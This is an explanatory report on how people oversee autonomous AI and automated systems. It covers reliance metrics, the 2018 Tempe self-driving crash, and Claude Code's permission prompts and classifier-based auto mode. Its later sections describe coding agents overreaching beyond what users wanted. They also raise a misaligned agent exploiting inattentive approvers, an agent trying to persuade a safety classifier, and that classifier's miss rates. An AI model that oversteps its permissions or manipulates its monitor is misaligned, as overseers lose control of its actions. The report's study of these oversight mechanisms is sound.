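# How people oversee autonomous AI systems: communicating uncertainty, points of intervention and reliance

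## What an overseer does, and how reliance is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an AI system, must notice when it goes wrong, and has the power to correct or stop it. This overseer is often whoever typed the request, but in a hospital or a control room it may be someone with a formal duty to watch. Much of the current interest in oversight concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or operating a browser, over many steps. A user gives an agent a goal, the agent plans and acts largely alone, and the user mostly supervises.

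Overseers can fail by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. Designers try to help with explanations, confidence scores, records of what the agent did and approval prompts. Any of these might help people tell good output from bad, but it might also just make them more or less willing to accept everything. That is much less useful, and some common measures don't distinguish between the two effects.

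### The overseer's work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, intervenes, and goes back to monitoring, because the intervention has changed the situation. In one example, a radiologist uses a tool that highlights suspected bleeding in head scans. The radiologist notices a false result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

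Before this loop begins, someone supervising an agent also needs to know what the system can do. A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system can do, how it does it and where it fails. An overseer with a good mental model knows where to look for failures. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), gives several reasons why good mental models of AI are hard to form. A system trained on data has no written rules for a user to inspect. Even its developers often don't know which features of a situation drive its output. The system can also change without its users noticing, so a mental model that was accurate last month may be wrong now.

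Next the overseer has to see what the system is doing. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between information being available and the overseer detecting it. The relevant cue has to reach the overseer early enough to matter, and the overseer then has to pick it out from everything else on the screen. Judging the cue is a further step, since a person can see evidence of a fault and misread it. To act in time, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is available and practical to use at that moment.

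An overseer needs to be able to tell when to stop a system and have a way to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that some arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a research seminar (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), adds that the overseer needs fitting intentions, a condition that has little to do with the interface. Someone whose employer rewards fast acceptance may know that an action should be stopped and be able to stop it, but still approve it.

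### Where the questions come from

Participants in that seminar called some of these problems "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and research on them goes back about forty years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft, where automation leaves the operator with two jobs, to monitor the machine and to take over when it fails. Automation makes both harder. Skills fade when people stop using them, yet the operator has to take over just when something unusual is happening. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way of checking its decisions. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, presented a theoretical model of situation awareness.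 IEEE's *Situational Awareness* page summarizes this as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. People who only watch tend to lose it, and researchers then describe them as "out of the loop". In a later paper, Endsley restated a consequence, the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and to be able to take over. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, added the question of why people rely on a machine, and much of the vocabulary below comes from their review.

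### Five roles for the user

How much an overseer can do depends on the role the designers have left for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. It compares them by following one request, for a research report, through all five levels. The model and tools stay the same throughout, which shows that autonomy is a design decision. Designers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

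| Level and user's role | Division of work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Full control; the agent's suggestions take effect only on approval |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the plan or the agent's work; take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and consults the user on preferences and expertise | Comment, pause, ask for changes; there may be no way to take over directly |
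| 4. Approver | The agent does the work and turns to the user only when blocked or before consequential actions | Supply a password or other missing item; approve or refuse |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log; press an emergency off switch |

Each role consists of a set of intervention points, the moments when an overseer can approve, correct, take over, stop or undo the agent's work. Going down the table, the user first loses the ability to take over the work, then any say in the plan. When writing a research report, for example, a level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should achieve, while a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

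Many agent products rely on the approver role for risky actions, and the essay leaves three questions about it open. The first is how to keep users from rubber-stamping requests once they have stopped paying attention. The second is how to detect and stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, that exploits this inattention to get risky actions approved. The third is how an agent can reliably determine which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The essay also suggests that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed environments and for tasks where user involvement demonstrably makes the result worse.

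### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on what the system does. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may have to use a tool they distrust.

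Over-reliance means accepting output or actions that are wrong. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting what is right, as some paper mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. Appropriate reliance means accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong. It depends on telling the two apart in each case and can't be inferred from a person's general level of trust.

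Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking the evidence. Presentation slides on the National Academies website distinguish it from complacency, where people stop monitoring the process and so miss the failure. A person with automation bias may be paying attention to the recommendation but not to the data behind it. Either can lead to over-reliance, but so can an honest attempt to check by someone who lacks the knowledge to spot the error, so a high rate of over-reliance doesn't by itself show that anyone was biased or lazy. Visible activity is also a poor guide to how carefully people are checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, point out that users can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while attending only superficially to the details that need their judgment.

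### A worked example

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. An overseer looks at each answer and accepts or rejects it.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The overseer accepted 14 of the 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 70%. They rejected 4 of the 80 right answers, so under-reliance is 5%. Suppose also that the overseer corrects every wrong answer they reject and replaces every right answer they reject with a wrong one. Then 76 + 6 = 82 answers end up right, two more than the AI system would have got right alone.

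The overall acceptance rate, 90%, shows none of this. Yet *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that acceptance is a common measure of reliance in research on classifiers and detection systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Even among these, eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, a figure that combines agreement with right advice and agreement with wrong advice.

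According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, signal detection theory applies wherever people must judge from noisy evidence, and it separates how well they can distinguish two states of the world from how cautiously they respond. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

The underlying picture is simple. Each answer leaves the overseer with some impression of how good it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions overlap, and some wrong answers look excellent. The overseer accepts everything above a certain cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average impression that wrong answers make. Response bias, which the criterion c measures, is where the overseer puts the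 cutoff. If the hit rate is the share of right answers accepted, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers accepted (over-reliance under another name), then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The standard version of the model, as Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* tutorial explains, assumes two bell curves of equal width. In the example the hit rate is 0.95 and the false alarm rate 0.70, which gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. A d′ of zero would mean that the overseer couldn't tell right from wrong. The criterion, c, is about −1.1, and the minus sign indicates a lean towards acceptance. Some papers define a hit the other way round. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI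 Is Allowed* (2026), for example, counts a corrected error as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c.

Now compare three overseers who all accept exactly 90 of the 100 answers, under the same assumption about what happens to rejected ones.

| Overseer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 76 | 14 | 1.1 | 82 |
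| A sharper one | 80 | 10 | about 2.5 | 90 |
| One who accepts nine in ten at random | 72 | 18 | 0 | 74 |

The sharper overseer's d′ includes a standard correction, because a hit rate of exactly 1 would make it infinite. The correction adds one half to each count of acceptances and one to each total. The random accepter does worse than the AI system alone. All three overseers have the same acceptance rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

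### What a shift in bias can and cannot do

Suppose a warning label makes the first overseer more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.1 and the cutoff moves until c is zero. The overseer now accepts about 57 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has dropped from 70% to 29%, which would look good in the summary of an experiment. But under-reliance has risen from 5% to 29%, and only about 71 answers end up right. With this sensitivity and these assumptions, no cutoff would bring that total much above 82. Raising d′ to 2 would allow about 89.

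More suspicion can still be the right choice, because the best cutoff depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as spoiling a right one, the first overseer's mistakes add up to 14 × 10 + 4 = 144 units of harm. After the warning label, the total is roughly 80. A design that only makes people stricter may be worth having where a single bad action can do serious damage, even though it doesn't teach them to recognise the bad action.

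### Limits of the measures

All these figures require known correct answers, which are usually unavailable outside the laboratory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies that users gave to chatbots' claims and recommendations, and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The transcripts don't establish whether users were right to question an answer or to carry on without doing so.

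Agreement with an AI is also weak evidence that the AI influenced the person. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, if a person had already reached the same answer alone, accepting the AI's version does not show reliance. To address this, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to change their answer. This method works for short questions but suits agents poorly, because a person who first did the whole task alone would have little reason to delegate it.

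The total of 82 also assumes that the overseer can fix every wrong answer they reject. If they spotted the six wrong answers but couldn't fix any of them, and still spoiled the four right ones, 76 answers would end up right, fewer than with no overseer. Timing also matters with an agent, because an overseer who correctly rejects an email after the agent has sent it has detected the error too late to prevent it.

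## The 2018 Tempe crash: supervising a self-driving car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself while an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had sensor logs, phone records and video of the operator, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the failure of oversight almost second by second.

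The pedestrian, whom Fortune (2019) identified as Elaine Herzberg, was 49. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, at a point with no crosswalk. It was dark, but the street lights were on.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg, and the path it predicted | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | The operator looks down towards her phone |
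| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | First detection, by radar; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, static | First detection by lidar, which measures distance with laser light |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, static | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve onto a straight |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, static | |
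| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, static, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Steering around is no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | The hold ends; an alert sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown |
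| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would probably follow the lane. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. For more than four seconds, as Herzberg crossed the road, it kept treating her as a new object, either standing still or moving along the next lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training prepared them for it.

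Uber called the hold on braking "action suppression". When a collision seemed imminent and only hard braking would prevent it, the software waited one second before braking so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take control. It gave no alert when that second began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

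In signal detection terms, the delay shifted the car's response bias. It reduced false alarms but slowed reactions to real hazards, and it did not make the software better at recognising pedestrians. Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the slower reactions.

### The operator's lapse

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows no interaction.

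An attentive driver could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. NTSB investigators estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. So she was able to respond to an alert, at least in a less urgent situation. In the crash itself, the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which left her to notice the danger unprompted.

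People are bad at this kind of watching. The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency and cited research in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare, which fits Endsley's automation conundrum. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Bainbridge's point that attention fades after about half an hour doesn't fit this case well, because the show was already playing when the car reached public roads. It seems more likely that the operator had already stopped expecting anything to happen when she set off.

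### The choices that made the lapse dangerous

The Volvo had its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming no response from the driver. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

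Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each test car. Until autumn 2017 there were two, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave the logging to the driver, on a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The second operator had been able to help watch for hazards and, as the NTSB noted, had also reminded the driver of her task.

Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators in these recordings who had broken the rule against using phones while supervising a car. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

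When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had brought back Volvo's safety systems and the second operator, limited the cars to 25 mph, and removed the action suppression delay. The company said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms at that speed.

### How long people take to respond

Uber's operator was supposed to monitor the road the whole time. Other systems let the driver read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. Takeover time is measured from that signal, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit.

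*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of takeover times, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, more than ten times what the alert in Tempe allowed. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

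In the review's within-study comparisons, drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, they took 1.41 seconds longer to respond to a request they could only see than to one they could hear. Age made no consistent difference. Drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to motivation, since people who have time use it to check their mirrors and settle into the seat. They concluded that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a short takeover time, because a quick response may just be a sign of an emergency.

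These averages understate the danger because they leave out drivers who never reacted, and because accidents come from the slowest responses. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so real cars may give quite different figures. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds.

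The experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended that cars give drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over, depending on the situation and on what the researchers counted as a good takeover. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from these recommended time budgets, about six seconds remained on average, so most of a sensible budget comes after the driver first moves the wheel or pedals. Drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the road, although this requires the car to predict how long a particular driver will need.

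### Control returns before understanding

Drivers need those extra seconds because they can take control of a car well before they know what is happening around it. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurance industry's accident research body (UDV), describes a simulator experiment with 60 people. After a very distracting drive, 90% looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. It took 12 to 15 seconds before they had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers used as signs that a driver was taking in the traffic situation.

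Extra time helps drivers check for hazards. In a simulator study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, drivers with four seconds' notice looked towards 29% of the places where a hazard might emerge. With six seconds, they looked towards 47%, still less than half. Situation awareness also seems to be only partly related to how quickly drivers respond. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness moved their eyes and pressed the mode switch sooner, but awareness added little to explaining how long they took to make their first deliberate driving input.

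British rules for automated lane keeping, which handles motorway driving without supervision, give the driver ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) examined whether that is enough. In two simulators, 97 people read, ate, drank, did puzzles or used a phone until roadworks or the end of congestion triggered a takeover request. Nobody told them about the ten-second rule. Many took over quickly, but some needed more than ten seconds, and few checked their mirrors.

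The phone users are the most worrying group because they often kept using their phones as they began to drive. This made their takeover times faster, so a study that measured only speed would have counted it as good performance. The researchers concluded that the variation between people raises concerns about the ten-second period, and called for clearer instructions on what a safe takeover involves. Participants had been told only to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe to do so, which may explain part of the variation.

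### What a driver monitor can see

After the crash, Uber fitted its test cars with an inward-facing camera system that tracks the driver's attention. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounds and a supervisor receives a report with the video. It's hard to say whether the chime would have sounded in time in Tempe, since the operator's last look down lasted only about five seconds. But on the first lap of the route, more than 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. A report of that could have reached a supervisor in time to call her before the crash.

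Cameras are one of several ways to monitor a driver. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals show whether a driver is physically ready to act, and Liang and colleagues regard them as well validated. Gaze strongly predicts a delayed response, but cameras can fail to measure it in poor light or when something blocks their view. Wearable devices that track heart rate might reveal something about a driver's mental state, but so far noise and the wearer's movements interfere with their signals, and the review treats them as optional.

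None of these sensors measures understanding directly. By UDV's figures, a camera that only checked for eyes on the road would have registered the driver as attentive roughly ten seconds before they had looked at the mirror and the speedometer. Monitoring is still useful because an overseer who isn't looking can't tell a good manoeuvre from a bad one, but a chime doesn't help them make that judgment once they are looking at the road again.

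Before the crash, US regulators required little of companies testing self-driving cars. Developers could choose whether to send the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, an assessment of their own safety measures, and Arizona did not require an application to test with a person in the car. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to check whether developers' safety measures included adequate monitoring of operators.

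### From cars to software agents

A software agent can usually wait for a person to respond. If it needs permission to delete some files, it can leave the request on the screen overnight with no harm beyond the delay. A car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres every second while its driver works out what is happening. The figures from driving research and the concern about getting a driver's hands back on the wheel therefore don't transfer to agents. Some agent actions are as hard to undo as a collision, but the agent can often stop before taking them.

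Stopping an agent gives its overseer control at once, but they still have to understand what it has been doing. This may be harder than in a car. A driver who looks up sees a road, which they have years of practice reading, while an agent's user may come back to several hours of commands and edited files. There is also a risk similar to the one with phone users in the British simulators, since someone who answers an agent's request within a second may not have read it, particularly after approving dozens of harmless ones.

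A software developer may leave out an automatic safeguard because a person is supposed to be watching, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking. That person then becomes the only protection against rare failures, the kind people are worst at catching.

Being able to pause is useful only if something prompts the pause. Uber's software reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes quiet failure as the worst case in automated driving, because drivers may not realise that they need to step in. An agent that has misunderstood its task can also fail quietly. It detects no problem, so it carries on without asking for help until its user happens to look.

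## Permission prompts in Claude Code: approving actions one at a time

A software agent can usually wait for an answer, so its designers can make it ask before every risky step. The AI company Anthropic took this approach with Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before most steps that edited files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic has since made an automatic check the default. It argues that this check protects users better than manual approval does, and has published usage figures and an experiment to support this.

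### What a prompt asks of the user

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, displayed before the agent runs a project's tests. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again for this kind of command, approve it and switch to the automatic check, or refuse. For a command like this one, "don't ask again" saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project. A user who refuses can add a comment, such as a suggestion for another approach, which the agent takes into account as it continues.

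A request to run the tests is easy to judge. With a less familiar command, the user has to work out what it will do on their computer, whether the task requires it, and whether they could undo it. The prompt may not include this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative.

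*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, ranks written plans and previews of file changes as the most informative for reviewers. Most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which the survey ranks among the least informative.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

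People may well approve requests without reviewing them carefully, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone. If 97% of the requests were fine, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%. The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret because the automatic check became available in March, and the people who switched to it may have answered prompts differently from those who kept approving actions themselves.

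Anthropic contrasts these figures with plan mode, where the agent studies the task and proposes a plan before it edits any source files. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions. One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge, because it describes the work in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about what they want. Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command, since the option is labelled "No, keep planning" and people use it to ask for changes. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. The 39% rejection rate shows that users don't accept everything an agent proposes, but not whether the plans they reject are the bad ones.

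Approving a plan doesn't mean approving every action that follows from it. A sensible plan to tidy up a database can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong table. When users accept a plan in Claude Code, they choose whether to review the edits one by one or leave the actions to the automatic check.

Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system). That figure overstates how many have given up on prompts, since it includes people who clicked only once, for a harmless command. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is a better indication. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands without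 a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run any code, so in practice they allow almost anything.

A saved rule may not reflect what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

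A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives better evidence of careless approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the difference could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at approval requests. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents.

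These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and approving a low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. This is harder to justify for files containing passwords or other secrets, yet 21% said they often approved reading such files without close review. People who approve actions automatically can still be monitoring their agents, since experienced Claude Code users also interrupt their agents more often.

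### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

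The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
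| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the reviewers to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The check alone caught 937, or 89.0%, so adding these reviewers would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The reviewers were also worse at catching the commands that the check missed. They caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

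Testers blocked dangerous commands less often as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may never have been reading the prompts.

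The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a decision it wanted to make. The test environment held none of the testers' own work, so they had little reason to protect it and may have been less careful than usual. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. The 89% depends on which dangerous commands the study used, and "clearly dangerous" ones are presumably easier for a classifier than the borderline cases that come up in real work.

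The most important missing figure is the share of safe commands that people refused, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused 3% of safe commands, as Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, their d′ would be zero, meaning their refusals were no better than random.

### People who did better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of mistake. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them (overreach), such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

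In one version of the experiment, 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, which means they could tell the two apart fairly well, and they took only about eight seconds per action. Some of their mistakes are debatable. For example, nearly nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would appreciate.

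The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the plain descriptions for the difference between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, and supervising was their only job. Overreach made up more than a third of what they saw, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in the middle of other work. As in Tempe, the rarity of failures could explain much of the gap. Yan's results do show that people without technical training can review actions usefully in some conditions.

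### Auto mode and the user's new role

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier handles most approvals. The classifier is a second language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's current documentation describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The table gives the main rules.

| Situation | What happens |
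|---|---|
| The agent reads files or edits them inside the project folder | The action runs without a check, with exceptions for protected files and the first read outside the folder |
| The agent does most other things, such as running commands that change something or using the network | The classifier allows or blocks the action |
| The user has written a rule that requires a prompt for this action | The user decides |
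| The classifier blocks an action | The agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue |
| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Permission prompts return until the user approves an action |

The classifier decides mainly from the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The removed text includes the short descriptions that accompany commands, which human reviewers see in their prompts.

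Users now approve fewer actions and give more instructions about what the agent may do. In the scheme of five user roles, they move from approver towards observer, though they can still set limits before the agent starts and while it works. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from uploading code until the user lifts the restriction. That protection can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that must never happen. Permission must also be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history unless the user names the branch, the line of work to be overwritten.

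People may not be good at setting limits in advance. In another version of the experiment by Yan, 35 people first wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was already at work. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for the people who had decided on every action without writing rules first.

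Asking people less often didn't make them noticeably more careful in that experiment either. In a third version, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who saw all 18 prompts. Claude Code's auto mode works differently, since its classifier can block an action by itself, but the result gives reason to doubt that people will check a prompt more carefully just because prompts have become rare.

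### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the version released in March. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. The most informative test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The system missed 17% of them, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

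In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, it might have treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem with different instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

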